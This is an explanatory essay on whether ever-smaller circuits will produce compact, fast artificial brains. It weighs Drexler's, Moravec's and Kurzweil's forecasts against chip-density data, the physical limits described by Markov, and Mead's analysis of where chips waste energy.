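# Will shrinking circuits give ever smaller and faster artificial brains?

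## What the claim says, with the sizes and speeds involved

In hardware engineering, an artificial brain is a machine whose circuits imitate nerve cells and the connections between them. Since the 1980s, writers on nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, including Eric Drexler and Ray Kurzweil, have argued that such circuits will keep shrinking, so that more fit in a given space and each runs faster. If this continues for long enough, they argue, hardware equal to a human brain should become small, cheap and far faster than a brain. Others dispute nearly every part of this argument. Some of the dispute is about facts, but much of it arises because people use words such as "nanometre", "neuron" and "speed" to mean different things.

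### Transistors and the "2 nm" label

A transistor is an electrical switch. Current runs through a short channel of silicon, and the voltage on an electrode called the gate turns that current on or off. Four transistors make a simple logic circuit, and six make one cell of SRAM, the fast memory on a processor chip. A chip is a piece of silicon with up to many billions of transistors under a dozen or more layers of metal wiring. In Live Science's *How small can a transistor get?*, Suman Datta, an electrical engineer at Georgia Tech, estimates that you would have to magnify a chip about a million times before you might begin to see the transistors.

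Every two or three years chipmakers bring out a new manufacturing generation, called a process node. Each node is named after a length, which used to match a real dimension on the chip. According to the *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2021 Update Executive Summary* (2021), from the engineers' professional body IEEE, the length of the gate through the 1970s and 1980s was about the same as half the distance between neighbouring wires, and that shared figure gave the node its name. Each generation cut it to 70% of the previous one. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.49, a transistor then took up about half the area, and circuit density (the number of transistors or memory cells per square millimetre) doubled.

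In the 1990s, makers of microprocessors wanted speed, so they shortened the gate faster than they narrowed the wiring, and the two lengths stopped matching. The journalist Samuel Moore (not Gordon Moore of Moore's Law) gives the example, in *The Node Is Nonsense*, of the "130 nm" node, whose gates were 70 nm long. Some companies began to name nodes by the average of the two lengths, and others used only the gate length. Eventually, by IEEE's account, companies named each new node by taking 70% of the previous node's number, whatever the actual dimensions on the silicon. Applying that rule three times, starting from 2, gives 1.4, 1 and 0.7.

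IEEE projects that the gates on a "2 nm" chip sit about 45 nm apart and its tightest wires about 20 nm apart. According to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, "2 nm" can stand for three different sets of dimensions at three companies. The labels are still shrinking. *IBM's 0.7nm chip claim revives debate over semiconductor node naming* (Liang, 2026) reports a research chip with nearly 100 billion transistors on an area the size of a fingernail. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) describes the plans of imec, a Belgian research centre whose work chipmakers follow closely. Imec does not mean that parts will measure 0.3 nm. Five silicon atoms span roughly 1 nm, so a part that size would be one or two atoms wide.

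The node name is close to useless for estimating how many artificial neurons will fit on a chip, so transistor density is the better measure. Moore puts the density at about 100 million transistors per square millimetre for the "7 nm" node, which was used in the better smartphones of 2020.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other neurons and sends out its own when enough of them arrive close together in time. This signal, called a spike, is an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels down a fibre called the axon. The axon meets another neuron at a synapse, where the spike releases chemicals that push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down.

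The strength of a synapse is how much its spikes affect the receiving neuron, and most neuroscientists think that the brain stores much of what it learns by changing these strengths. Prati (2016), in *Atomic scale nanoelectronics for quantum neuromorphic devices*, sorts the changes by how long they last. Some fade within a second, while others persist for hours or days. A synapse commonly strengthens if its spikes keep arriving a few milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens if they keep arriving just after. Hardware that closely imitates the brain has to reproduce at least some of this behavior.

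The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. It comes from four male brains, which Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group analysed in 2009. Goriely (2024) calculated in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, by Roberto Lent's group, produced an average of 67 billion, with a range for the true average of about 61 to 73 billion. The two ranges meet only at about 73 billion, and nobody has a convincing explanation for the difference. Lent still defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025).

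This disagreement hardly matters for comparing brains with hardware, because estimates of how much computing a brain does differ by a factor of a thousand. An error of a third in the neuron count is small by comparison.

Scientific American's *The brain, solved* gives the number of synapses as about 100 trillion, or 10^14, which is more than a thousand for each neuron. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives the brain's volume as about 1,350 cubic centimetres and its power use as 15 to 25 watts, though most writers say 20 watts. Dividing the counts by the volume gives an average of around 64,000 neurons and 74 million synapses per cubic millimetre.

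A cubic millimetre of brain has about as many synapses as a square millimetre of "7 nm" chip has transistors. This comparison makes the chip look better than it is, because synapses fill the brain's whole volume, while the transistors on an ordinary chip form a single layer. Imitating a synapse also takes more than one transistor. Prati reports that conventional silicon needs at least ten to match the response of one experimental synapse device.

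The brain's main weakness seems to be speed. The fastest axons carry spikes at about 100 metres per second and many are far slower, so a spike needs a millisecond or more to cross the head. An electrical pulse in a good cable travels about a million times faster than the fastest spikes. The most striking part of the claim, that an artificial brain would think much faster than a person, starts from this difference in speed.

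### What counts as an artificial neuron

The claim about shrinking concerns hardware. In hardware, an artificial neuron is a circuit or a single device that imitates a nerve cell, and an artificial synapse is the part that stores the strength of one connection. The neurons in software neural networks, by contrast, are numbers in the memory of an ordinary computer. A neuromorphic chip is one on which many artificial neurons communicate by spikes. Rabaey (2022), in *Of Brains and Computers*, traces the word "neuromorphic" to Carver Mead of Caltech, who used it for analogue circuits, and adds that people now also apply it to digital circuits, circuits that mix analogue and digital, and software. This broad usage is a problem here because engineers build artificial neurons in three quite different ways, and better transistors do not help all of them equally.

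An analogue neuron uses the physics of the circuit directly, with a capacitor (a component that stores charge) standing in for the cell. Incoming spikes add charge to the capacitor, some of the charge leaks away, and when the voltage passes a threshold the circuit emits a spike and resets. In Prati's description, a full version has synapse blocks that turn arriving spikes into currents, a block for the cell body, and further circuits for the branching fibres that carry signals in and out. Each neuron has its own patch of silicon, and all the neurons run at the same time. Prati notes that designers have generally used the old 180 nm node for such circuits, because small differences between transistors do little harm at that size.

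Digital designs instead store each neuron's voltage as a number in SRAM, along with the strengths of its synapses. A shared arithmetic circuit fetches the numbers for one neuron, calculates the new voltage, checks it against the threshold, writes the result back and moves on to the next neuron. One physical circuit can serve hundreds or thousands of neurons this way, so the space each neuron takes up is mostly memory.

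The remaining approach is to find a single device that already behaves like a neuron or a synapse, so that one small part would do a job that otherwise needs a whole circuit. Many of the candidates are memristors, two-terminal devices whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. Prati describes a related device made from silver sulphide, in which voltage pulses draw silver atoms out of one electrode towards another across a tiny gap. After a few widely spaced pulses, the atoms do not form a complete bridge and the effect fades, like a short-lived change in a real synapse. Frequent pulses complete the bridge, and the change lasts. A device that acts as a neuron needs to stay off while its input builds up, switch on abruptly at some threshold, and then recover.

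### Three meanings of speed

Switching delay is the time that one transistor or logic gate takes to change state. Switching a transistor means putting charge on its gate. The amount of charge is the capacitance C times the voltage V, and a current I delivers it, so the time is about CV/I. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Update More Moore* (2020) uses CV/I as its basic measure of transistor speed. In modern chips the delay is roughly a picosecond, a trillionth of a second.

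Clock rate is the number of steps a whole digital chip takes per second. It is much lower than the switching delay would suggest, because each step must be long enough for a signal to pass through a long chain of gates and the wires between them, and because a faster clock produces more heat. IEEE gave 3.1 GHz as the typical figure for 2020, or one step about every 320 picoseconds.

Speed-up over biology is how many times faster an artificial network runs than real nerve cells carrying out the same activity. A machine that reproduces one second of brain activity in a millisecond has a speed-up of 1,000.

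This last number is the one people care about when they ask whether an artificial brain would be fast, and it can't be worked out from the other two alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that a digital chip has a clock rate of 1 GHz, and that each of its arithmetic circuits serves 1,000 neurons and needs 100 clock steps to update one of them. A full round takes 100,000 steps, or a tenth of a millisecond. If each round moves the network forward by one millisecond of biological time, the speed-up is 10. If each circuit serves 10,000 neurons instead, the speed-up falls to 1, although the transistors and the clock are as fast as before. A designer of this sort of chip therefore has to trade the number of neurons against their speed.

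The formula CV/I also applies to analogue neurons, with the neuron's capacitor in place of the transistor's gate. Suppose, for illustration, that a capacitor of one picofarad has to climb by half a volt before the neuron fires. A steady current of 50 picoamperes takes 10 milliseconds to do this, which is a lifelike pace. Raising the current to 50 nanoamperes cuts the time to 10 microseconds, a speed-up of 1,000 without shrinking anything. Within wide limits, the designer can choose an analogue neuron's speed, and a designer who wants the chip to handle live sound or video has good reason to choose a speed-up of 1.

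A neuron's spike lasts a millisecond, which is a billion times longer than a transistor's picosecond switching delay and about three million times longer than a clock step. These ratios don't show how much faster electronics is than the brain, because they leave out how many transistor flips or clock ticks it takes to do what a neuron does in that millisecond.

### Two meanings of nanotechnology

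In the broad official sense, nanotechnology is any work with structures smaller than about 100 nm. Chipmaking has met that definition since around 2001, when the "130 nm" node, with its 70 nm gates, went into production. But Drexler used the word for a proposed technology that would build products atom by atom with molecular machines. This is now usually called molecular manufacturing, and nobody has built a factory that does it.

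Chipmaking and molecular manufacturing have very different evidence behind them. Moore writes that since Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, the length and width of a transistor have shrunk by a factor of roughly 1,000, and the number on a chip has grown about 15-million-fold. Molecular manufacturing has designs and calculations, some of them careful, but no series of products from which to draw a trend. Progress in chips therefore gives little support to a forecast that relies on molecular manufacturing, and if chips stopped shrinking, that alone would not refute it. Devices like the silver sulphide switch work by moving small numbers of atoms, but they belong with chipmaking because people make them with ordinary laboratory methods rather than molecular machines.

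### The claim in four steps

With the words sorted out, the argument needs four things to be true.

1. Circuit density keeps rising. There have to be more transistors or memory cells in each square millimetre (or, if chipmakers stack them, above it), and a smaller number in the name of the node does not count.
2. Smaller parts are faster. For a single transistor CV/I makes this plausible, since a smaller gate has less capacitance to charge. Whether whole chips speed up along with their transistors is another matter.
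3. Artificial neurons get both gains. This is the step that people most often take for granted. A neuron's capacitor need not shrink when transistors do, a digital neuron is mostly SRAM, and a single-device neuron may owe nothing to transistors at all.
4. The result can be counted in brains and dated. That takes an exchange rate between hardware and brains, and *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* cites estimates from 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second. Rabaey considers any educated statement of equivalence premature.

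The steps can fail separately, with different consequences. If density rises but speed does not, brain-equivalent hardware (hardware that does as much computing as a brain, by some stated estimate) could still become small and cheap, but it would be no quicker than a person. If the gains do not extend to artificial neurons, chips can keep improving for decades without bringing a machine made of such neurons any closer. If only the counting fails, the machines might arrive more or less as described, but no one could say in advance when.

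## The case that smaller brain-like circuits will be more numerous and faster

The physicist Richard Feynman made an early version of the argument in a lecture to the American Physical Society at Caltech on 29 December 1959, when computers filled rooms. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960), the printed text of the lecture, he guessed that a machine able to do things like recognise a face might have to be the size of the Pentagon. Its size would also make it slow, because no signal could cross it faster than light, so faster computers would have to be smaller.

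Afflictor's *Why Can't We Make Them Very Small, Make Them Of Little Wires* reprints Feynman's proposal for wires 10 or 100 atoms thick (roughly 2 to 20 nm) and circuits a few thousand angstroms (a few hundred nanometres) across. The tightest wires on a "2 nm" chip are probably around 10 nm wide, given their 20 nm spacing, so chipmakers have more or less reached the wire size Feynman proposed. He admitted he had no practical method, and he gave no dates. Eric Drexler later took up the idea and proposed a method, and Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who also took it up, gave dates.

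### Drexler: copy the brain in faster parts

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) divides technology into two styles, bulk and molecular. Bulk technology handles atoms in large groups. It includes flint axes, steel and even silicon chips, since chipmakers still cook, coat and etch, and a transistor of the 1980s held trillions of atoms. Molecular technology, now called molecular manufacturing, would use machines that Drexler calls assemblers. The artificial brain in chapter 5 would be one of its products.

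The argument starts from the idea that engineers could copy a brain without understanding thought. They would need to know how each kind of neuron and synapse responds to signals, and how the parts connect. They could then build electronic parts that respond the same way, connect them in the same pattern, and expect the whole to behave like the original. Engineers would not have to write down what thinking consists of, which AI researchers had failed to do for decades. But they would need an enormous amount of detail about real brains. Drexler expects molecular machines to supply that too, by going to chosen places in a cell, grabbing molecules and analysing them.

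Electronic circuits could also run much faster than brains. A synapse responds in about a millisecond or a little less. According to Drexler, experimental electronic switches were already about 10^8 times faster, which is roughly 10 picoseconds, and electronic signals travel about 10^6 times faster than nerve signals. Suppose, for illustration, that one step of brain activity takes a millisecond of switching and a millisecond of travel. In an electronic copy, the switching would take 10 picoseconds and the travel 1,000 picoseconds, making the copy about two million times faster. Since travel would take up nearly all of that time, shortening the wires would help much more than improving the switches.

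A real synapse changes with use, so a plain switch can't replace it. Drexler gives every synapse its own nanocomputer, a mechanical computer made of molecular parts, which tracks the signals passing through and directs other tiny machines to modify the switch. In the book's notes, he allows for 10^15 synapses, ten times the usual estimate, and 0.0003 cubic micrometres for each nanocomputer, which comes to 0.3 cubic centimetres in total. Memory takes up another 0.3 cubic centimetres. The wires, which are shorter than the brain's fibres and a hundred times thinner, add only about 0.01 cubic centimetres. The whole structure would fit in less than a cubic centimetre. A real brain is about 11 times as wide, so signals in the copy would travel less than a tenth as far, and Drexler raises the possible speed-up to more than ten million.

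The arithmetic is right, but the case depends heavily on the nanocomputer. Drexler wants to fit the equivalent of a 1980s microprocessor into 0.0003 cubic micrometres, a cube 67 nm on a side. On a "2 nm" chip, the gates of neighbouring transistors are 45 nm apart. Building such a computer would take molecular manufacturing, not just better conventional chipmaking.

### The machine the size of a mug

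Drexler also describes a more cautious design, a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, honeycombed with circuit-lined cooling channels. It runs a million times faster than a brain rather than ten million. It draws 15 megawatts of electricity, and three tons of water a minute carry the heat away. Every ten seconds it does as much design work as a human engineer does in a year of eight-hour days.

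These figures agree with one another:

- **Power:** Fifteen watts, the low end of the range for a brain, times a million is 15 megawatts.
- **Water:** Three tons a minute is 50 kilograms a second. Fifteen megawatts puts 300 kilojoules into each kilogram, enough to warm it by about 72°C. Water that goes in at 20°C comes out at just over 90°C, which fits Drexler's description of it as boiling hot.
- **Work:** Ten seconds at a millionfold speed-up is ten million seconds of thinking, or about 2,780 hours. A year of eight-hour days with no days off is 2,920 hours, and most engineers work nearer 2,000.
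- **A morning's work:** A note to another chapter has such systems doing several centuries of design work in a morning. Four hours times a million is about 456 years.

The agreement shows that Drexler did the sums properly, but it isn't separate evidence that the machine would work. The figures all follow from assuming that the machine runs a million times faster than a brain and that each event in it uses as much energy as the same event in a brain. Cooling this version would already be a serious problem. If an artificial synapse needed ten times the energy of a real one, the machine would need 150 megawatts and thirty tons of cooling water a minute.

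Drexler uses the picture to show what people could build, and doesn't mean it literally. In a note, he calls the water pipe bolted to the block "a somewhat silly image", since assemblers could make better connectors and cooling systems. But he adds that a description of fully advanced hardware might sound like "a bogus prediction of what will be built".

A fast thinker might still have to wait for slow experiments. Drexler answers that an assembler's arm can make about a million movements in the time a human arm takes to make one, so molecular experiments would keep up with the thinking. This is a good answer for molecular experiments, but faster arms would not speed up a test flight or a trial of a drug that takes months to act.

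Drexler's claim about speed is also conditional. In a 1989 remark quoted by Kurzweil (2005) in *The Singularity Is Near*, he says that "if you can build genuine AI", people could build systems that think a million times faster than a person. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, reports that computer power had grown 10,000-fold since the first edition, while revolutionary advances in machine intelligence "continued to await new ideas". Copying a brain was supposed to make those ideas unnecessary, but it needed molecular manufacturing, which had not arrived either.

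In his foreword to *Engines of Creation*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined intelligent machines made of trillions of nanoscopic devices. These are not quite artificial neurons. Each would make descriptions, compare them with recorded patterns and draw on memories of earlier experiments. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) went further and expected people eventually to replace their brains entirely, using nanotechnology. He also looked forward to "mind children" that think a million times faster than people do. Drexler gives the same figure, but Minsky's shouldn't count as independent support for it, since it probably comes from the same comparison of nerve signals with electronic ones.

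### Moravec: the engineers have been wrong before

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, plotted how many millions of instructions per second (MIPS) $1,000 had bought since 1900. Mechanical and electromechanical calculators improved a thousandfold on hand calculation by 1940, and electronic computers brought a further millionfold improvement by 1980. Computing per $1,000 doubled about every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.

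"The keynote for advancing computation is miniaturization," Moravec writes, because smaller components have less inertia, work faster on less energy, and leave room for more of them. The moving parts shrank first, from the gears of mechanical calculators to small electrical contacts and then to bunches of electrons. The structures around them shrank next, from thumb-sized vacuum tubes to fly-sized transistors and then to specks on a chip. Moravec is thus generalizing from a century of machines, most of which contained no silicon.

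Moravec had already heard the objection that shrinking has to stop somewhere. In the mid-1970s, when chips held about ten thousand components and their details approached 3 micrometres, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that shrinking was near its limit. The details were barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them. Each component contained so few of the impurity atoms that give silicon its electrical properties that the engineers expected chance variation to soon spoil most components. They also predicted that wires would interfere with their neighbours, chips would overheat, and stray radiation would wipe small memory cells.

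All of these were real problems, and engineers solved them well enough to keep shrinking circuits. They switched to light of shorter wavelength, placed impurities more precisely, lowered the voltage, improved the insulators and heat sinks, and stopped using slightly radioactive packaging. According to Moravec, many solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, but the experts who wrote the warnings had barely noticed them because they were busy perfecting the existing process. He adds that the money to develop these solutions arrived only when the need became urgent.

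In 1996, worries about shrinking circuits returned in scientific magazines and national newspapers. A new factory now cost around a billion dollars. Details were reaching 0.1 micrometres, and electrons would soon "tunnel" out of the transistors, leaking through barriers meant to hold them. Wiring was crowding out the components, and heat was rising. Moravec replied that cheaper factories could make the same chips in smaller numbers and at a higher price each, so the billion-dollar plants were a sign of fierce competition. He added that the articles had overlooked new devices already in laboratories.

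The two false alarms are a good reason to distrust a confident announcement that progress is about to end, but a weaker reason to expect progress to continue. The next warning could still be right. Heat and crowded wiring appear in both the 1970s list and the 1996 list, because engineers had only postponed those problems.

Among the new devices, Moravec had most hope for single-electron transistors and quantum dots. An ordinary transistor relies on the smooth flow of many electrons, and it works poorly when it is small enough for their wave-like behaviour to matter. In Moravec's description, the new devices use the interference of those waves to switch, so they work better as they get smaller. At the sizes of the 1990s, a little heat was enough to scramble the interference pattern, so most demonstrations took place within a few degrees of absolute zero. Shrinking the device widens the pattern,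 which then takes more energy to disturb. At about 10 nm, the devices should work at room temperature, with over a thousand times the density of 1998 circuits, possibly a thousand times the speed, and much lower power use.

Switches made of single molecules might pack a billion times more circuitry into a given volume, but Moravec did not think that humanlike robots needed them. He expected existing methods to last about another decade, quantum devices to gradually take over on the same chips, and home computers to match a brain before 2030. That date depends on an estimate of 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, scaled up from the retina. Moravec's later essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* estimates that personal computers are a million times less powerful than a brain and will catch up in two or three decades. A factor of a million is about 20 doublings, which take 20 years at one a year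 and 30 years at one every 18 months.

Moravec's machine is an ordinary computer, without the artificial neurons of Drexler's. It runs efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Simulating the neurons one by one, he says, would probably take more computing power. The machine is not especially fast, because he thinks robots that deal with people do best at a human pace. He instead uses the gains from shrinking circuits to make a brain's worth of computing cheap, at around $1,000. Someone could accept all of this and still think a millionfold speed-up is unrealistic.

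### Kurzweil: when one technology runs out, another takes over

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, accepts that every method of making computers, which he calls a paradigm, reaches a limit. Shrinking transistors on a flat chip is one example. Each paradigm improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, so its progress over time forms an S-curve. As it levels off, research money moves to possible replacements. The next paradigm starts its own S-curve from a higher point, and a chain of these curves can add up to steady exponential growth even though each one ends.

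By Kurzweil's count, computing had already been through five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Engineers spent the 1950s making vacuum tubes smaller until they could shrink them no further. By about 1960 transistors had a strong market in portable radios, so a working replacement was available when computers needed one. Kurzweil expected progress in flat chips to level off before 2020, and three-dimensional molecular circuits to follow.

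The case for building circuits in three dimensions comes from comparing chips with brains. Each connection in the brain performs only about 200 calculations per second, which Kurzweil puts at at least a million times slower than electronic circuits. But the brain packs an enormous number of connections into a volume, working at once. If engineers could stack electronics as densely as brain tissue, they would combine that parallelism with the speed of electronic circuits. In 2005, Matrix Semiconductor was already selling memory chips with several layers of transistors.

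Kurzweil thought carbon nanotubes were the most promising material for the circuits. These are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms, as little as one nanometre across. Peter Burke's group at the University of California, Irvine, had run nanotube circuits at 2.5 GHz, and Burke put the theoretical limit at about 1,000 GHz. Some nanotubes behave as plain wires and can't switch, but researchers at Berkeley and Stanford automated their removal. Nanotubes also tend to grow in all directions, but a company called Nantero made a wafer with ten billion properly aligned nanotube junctions.

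Kurzweil estimates that a cubic inch of mature nanotube circuitry could be up to 100 million times as powerful as a human brain. He assumes a brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, so the circuitry would have to perform 10^24. A trillion switches could do this if each completed one calculation every picosecond. Each switch would have a cube of space about 2.5 micrometres wide, which is far wider than a nanotube. Even if each calculation took a thousand switches, each switch would still have a cube about 250 nm wide. Fitting the switches in is much easier than running them all at that speed while supplying power and removing heat.

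*The Singularity Is Near* says that smaller transistors are faster because electrons have less distance to travel. The book's own numbers suggest that this explanation is incomplete. It says that chip features halve in size every 5.4 years, which makes them about 47 times smaller over 30 years, and that transistors became about 1,000 times faster over a similar period. Shorter distances alone would account for a factor of 47, so something else must have supplied the remaining factor of about 20, and it might not continue for as long as the shrinking does.

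Some people think that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the industry publishes a roadmap and organises its research to meet it. Kurzweil answers that similar curves appear where no such plan explains them. The growth in computing per dollar began decades before integrated circuits. Magnetic disks also improved exponentially, although different engineers at different companies were solving a different technical problem. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the sixth paradigm will arrive on time, since the four earlier transitions between paradigms are a small sample.

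The theory also makes it easy to excuse failures. Kurzweil describes "false pretenders", new technologies that challenge an old one too early and lose, as the cassette tape did against the vinyl record before the compact disc succeeded. This is a reasonable description of how technologies compete, but if nanotubes disappointed, Kurzweil could call them a false pretender and wait for the next candidate. The general claim that a new technology will replace the old one is therefore much harder to test than the particular claim about nanotubes.

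Kurzweil believes that the doubling time itself keeps getting shorter, so he expects even a large error in his estimate of the brain's computing power to cause only a short delay. If he has underestimated that power by a factor of a thousand, he says, the delay is about eight years, and for a factor of a million it is about fifteen. A factor of a thousand is ten doublings. At the rate he gives for the number of elements per square millimetre, one doubling every 2.7 years, the delays would be 27 and 54 years. His short delays therefore depend on total computing per dollar continuing to grow much faster than circuit density.

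### Arguing from a trend and arguing from physics

Moravec and Kurzweil measure how fast computing has improved, explain why, and project the trend forward. Drexler instead describes a machine and asks whether any natural law rules it out. He says his book explores "consequences of physics and broad principles" and does not track the technologies and trends of its time.

A trend can give a date for the next step, but it can't guarantee that the step is possible. A design can offer that guarantee, but the description of a sapphire block doesn't indicate whether anyone will build it, or whether to expect it in 2030 or 2300.

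An objection to one argument therefore need not apply to the other. If chip factories become too expensive, or transistors can't get any smaller, Moravec's timetable is in trouble, and so is Kurzweil's unless a replacement is ready, but Drexler's argument is unaffected. If assemblers turn out to be impossible, Drexler's claims about the cubic centimetre and the mug fail, but Moravec's argument is barely affected, because he said that humanlike robots would probably arrive without molecular computers. If real neurons depend on details that an electronic copy leaves out, that is a serious problem for Drexler but not for Moravec, who never proposed to copy them.

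The best outside check on the design argument came in 2006. Congress had asked the National Research Council to review the US government's nanotechnology programme, and a committee examined *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book of 1992. According to Drexler, the committee looked at error rates, operating speed and energy efficiency, and wrote that these "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". It called for experiments. Drexler was pleased, after years of officials dismissing the subject. But the verdict was cautious, and the artificial brain needs enormous quantities of this machinery.

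Drexler and Kurzweil each borrow the other's kind of argument. To suggest that molecular manufacturing may come sooner than people think, Drexler points out that microelectronics and DNA technology improved more than a billionfold in fifty years, and says that the developments leading to molecular manufacturing will share this dynamism. This trend argument is weak because the trend belongs to other technologies. Kurzweil, in turn, uses laboratory nanotubes to make the sixth paradigm look concrete. The nanotubes are evidence that small, fast switches are possible, but very little evidence that anyone will make trillions of them cheaply by the time flat chips stop improving, as his timetable requires.

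## The case that shrinking alone will not deliver this

Moravec was reassured that experts had twice wrongly announced the end of shrinking, but some of the industry's optimistic forecasts were wrong too. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), Markov, a chip-design researcher at the University of Michigan, recalls a forecast that processors at the "45 nm" node would run at 10 GHz, when they actually ran at 3 to 4 GHz. He blames forecasters for assuming solutions long before anyone had developed or tested them, and for overlooking important limits.

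Counting false alarms doesn't settle much, because there were also false promises. Markov prefers to examine each limit separately, asking what assumptions it rests on and how close current technology is to it.

### Which limits gave way, and which are firm

Markov sorts limits into five levels, using a classification from the electrical engineer James Meindl and colleagues. Fundamental limits come from physics, such as the speed of light. Material limits come from the properties of substances, such as how easily electrons move through silicon. Device limits concern a single transistor, circuit limits concern wires and heat, and system limits include software, testing and cost.

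Chips run into limits at different levels at different times. Until about 2000, logic gates caused most of the delay on a chip, and since then wires have. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor because it produced so much heat that it needed awkward cooling. At about the same time, Dennard scaling (the rule that smaller transistors get faster without using more power per unit area) stopped working.

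Chipmakers have already passed some limits that seemed to be set by basic physics. According to the usual formula for focusing light, light with a wavelength of 193 nm can't print details much smaller than 69 nm, but chipmakers used it for the "45 nm" to "22 nm" nodes. The formula was correct, but people had assumed that the mask (the stencil the light shines through) must look like the pattern on the chip. Engineers distorted the mask so that the blurred image came out right.

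The insulating layer under a transistor's gate had thinned to about 0.5 nm, or a few atoms, and current leaked through it. Engineers raised the channel into a fin and wrapped the gate around it, which let the gate control the channel well with a thicker insulator. Markov expected this to allow several more generations of transistors.

Other limits are too loose to matter. Moore's Law could continue for 150 years according to one calculation from basic physics and 600 according to another, while the industry's own roadmap projected 10 to 20 years from 2014. Chips also operate far above the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

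The firm limits mostly concern space and communication. Because atoms have a fixed spacing, Markov puts the limit at about one device per nanometre, even for radical new designs. A metal wire cannot be both thin and fast, because a thin wire has more resistance and a thick one interacts more with its neighbours. In the fast chips of 2014, 50 to 80% of the gates only boosted signals along wires instead of doing logic.

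Markov singles out one limit, which Fisher derived in 1988, as reasonably tight. It applies to a space filled with tiny processors, where a signal takes one step to reach the next processor. After *t* steps, an answer can only depend on processors within a distance of *t*. There are roughly *t*² of those on a flat chip and *t*³ in a solid block. Each has done at most *t* operations, so at most about *t*³ operations on the chip or *t*⁴ in the block can have contributed to the answer. A job with a trillion operations that all matter therefore takes at least about 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a block. Adding processors doesn't help, because they are too far away to contribute in time.

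This limit is a problem for anyone who expects the useful work done by three-dimensional circuits to grow in proportion to the number of parts, as Kurzweil's cubic inch of nanotubes might suggest. It is much less of a problem for Drexler's copy of a brain, because the brain works under the same limit with far slower signals. A copy with the same connections and faster signals could still be faster than the original.

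Markov is also doubtful about the replacements. Quantum dots, which Moravec had hoped for, can switch a trillion times a second but make it hard to communicate over a distance. Markov also thought that at the end of Moore's Law, probably only general processors, graphics chips, reprogrammable chips and dense memory would justify the cost of the newest manufacturing, and that specialised circuits would use older processes. Neuromorphic chips are specialised circuits with a small market, so they might not get the smallest transistors even if those exist. A neuromorphic chip that sold as well as graphics chips would not have this problem.

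Computing could still improve despite these limits. In *The End of Moore's Law* (IEEE Computer Society, 2017), Thomas Theis and Philip Wong expect research to move from miniaturisation to new devices, new ways of combining chips, and new architectures.

### Mead: most of the waste is outside the transistor

Carver Mead, who founded neuromorphic engineering, had a different reason for thinking that shrinking would not be enough. His 1990 paper *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* compared the energy that chips and brains use for one operation. A microprocessor of the time did about 10 million operations a second on about one watt, or 10⁻⁷ joules each. For the brain, Mead counted each arrival of a spike at a synapse as an operation, and assumed that each synapse receives about ten spikes a second and that the whole brain uses a few watts. By this count, the brain was about a billion times more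 efficient.

Mead expected shrinking to make chips 100 times more energy-efficient before transistors became too small to work. Digital chips would then still be 10 million times less efficient than a brain, and a digital machine doing as much processing as one brain would need 10 megawatts. Drexler's mug-sized machine would need only 50% more power than that to run a million times faster than a brain, because he assumed that its parts would be as efficient as a brain's.

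Mead then asked where the energy went. Switching one transistor took only about a millionth of the energy of one digital operation. He found two causes for this, and the rest of the gap follows from his figures:

| Part of the 1990 gap | Factor | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Charging long wires as well as gates | 100 | Keeping data near where the chip uses it |
| Switching many transistors per operation | 10,000 | Using the transistor's own physics |
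| Energy to switch one transistor | about 1,000 | Shrinking, for a factor of 100 |

A factor of a million comes from how engineers use transistors, and only a factor of 100 was available from making them smaller. Mead had already built digital chips with more local wiring, which cut power use by a factor of 10 to 100.

A less obvious approach is to compute with the transistor's own physics. A digital chip uses transistors only as switches, reducing every signal to a 1 or a 0, so it needs thousands of them to multiply two numbers. But at low voltages, a transistor's current rises exponentially with the voltage on its gate, much as the current through a nerve membrane rises with the voltage across it. Joining two wires adds their currents without any logic gates. A patch of silicon surrounded by insulator can hold a charge almost indefinitely, so the amount of charge can store the strength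 of a synapse.

Mead's group tested the idea on chips that imitate the retina and the inner ear. By his estimate, these used about 10,000 times less energy per operation than digital chips made with the same technology, though still 100,000 times more than the brain. This is good evidence that digital chips waste energy, but the test favours the idea, because a silicon retina does one fixed job and the result depends on how many digital operations you think that job equals.

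Mead also worked out how wiring must change as a network grows. If each neuron has *p(L)* wires of length *L* and width *W*, the area of wire per neuron is the integral of *W·L·p(L)* from the shortest length, which he sets to 1, to the width of the network. If *p(L)* falls as 1/*L*², that area grows only as the logarithm of the network's width, so a network 1,000 times wider needs about 7*W* more wire area per neuron. If *p(L)* falls only as 1/*L*, the area grows in proportion to the width, and wire soon leaves no room for anything else. The same rule holds in three dimensions. A large artificial brain therefore needs mostly short connections, however small its parts are.

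Mead underestimated how far transistors could shrink. He thought they would stop working soon after their smallest dimensions reached 100 nm, but production chips had 70 nm gates by about 2001. Stanford's *Our Technology*, a page from the laboratory of Mead's former student Kwabena Boahen, still credits Mead with correctly predicting the gap of 10 million. That figure compares a computer's instruction with the activation of one synapse, which may not be equal amounts of work. The way Mead divided the gap is more useful than its exact size.

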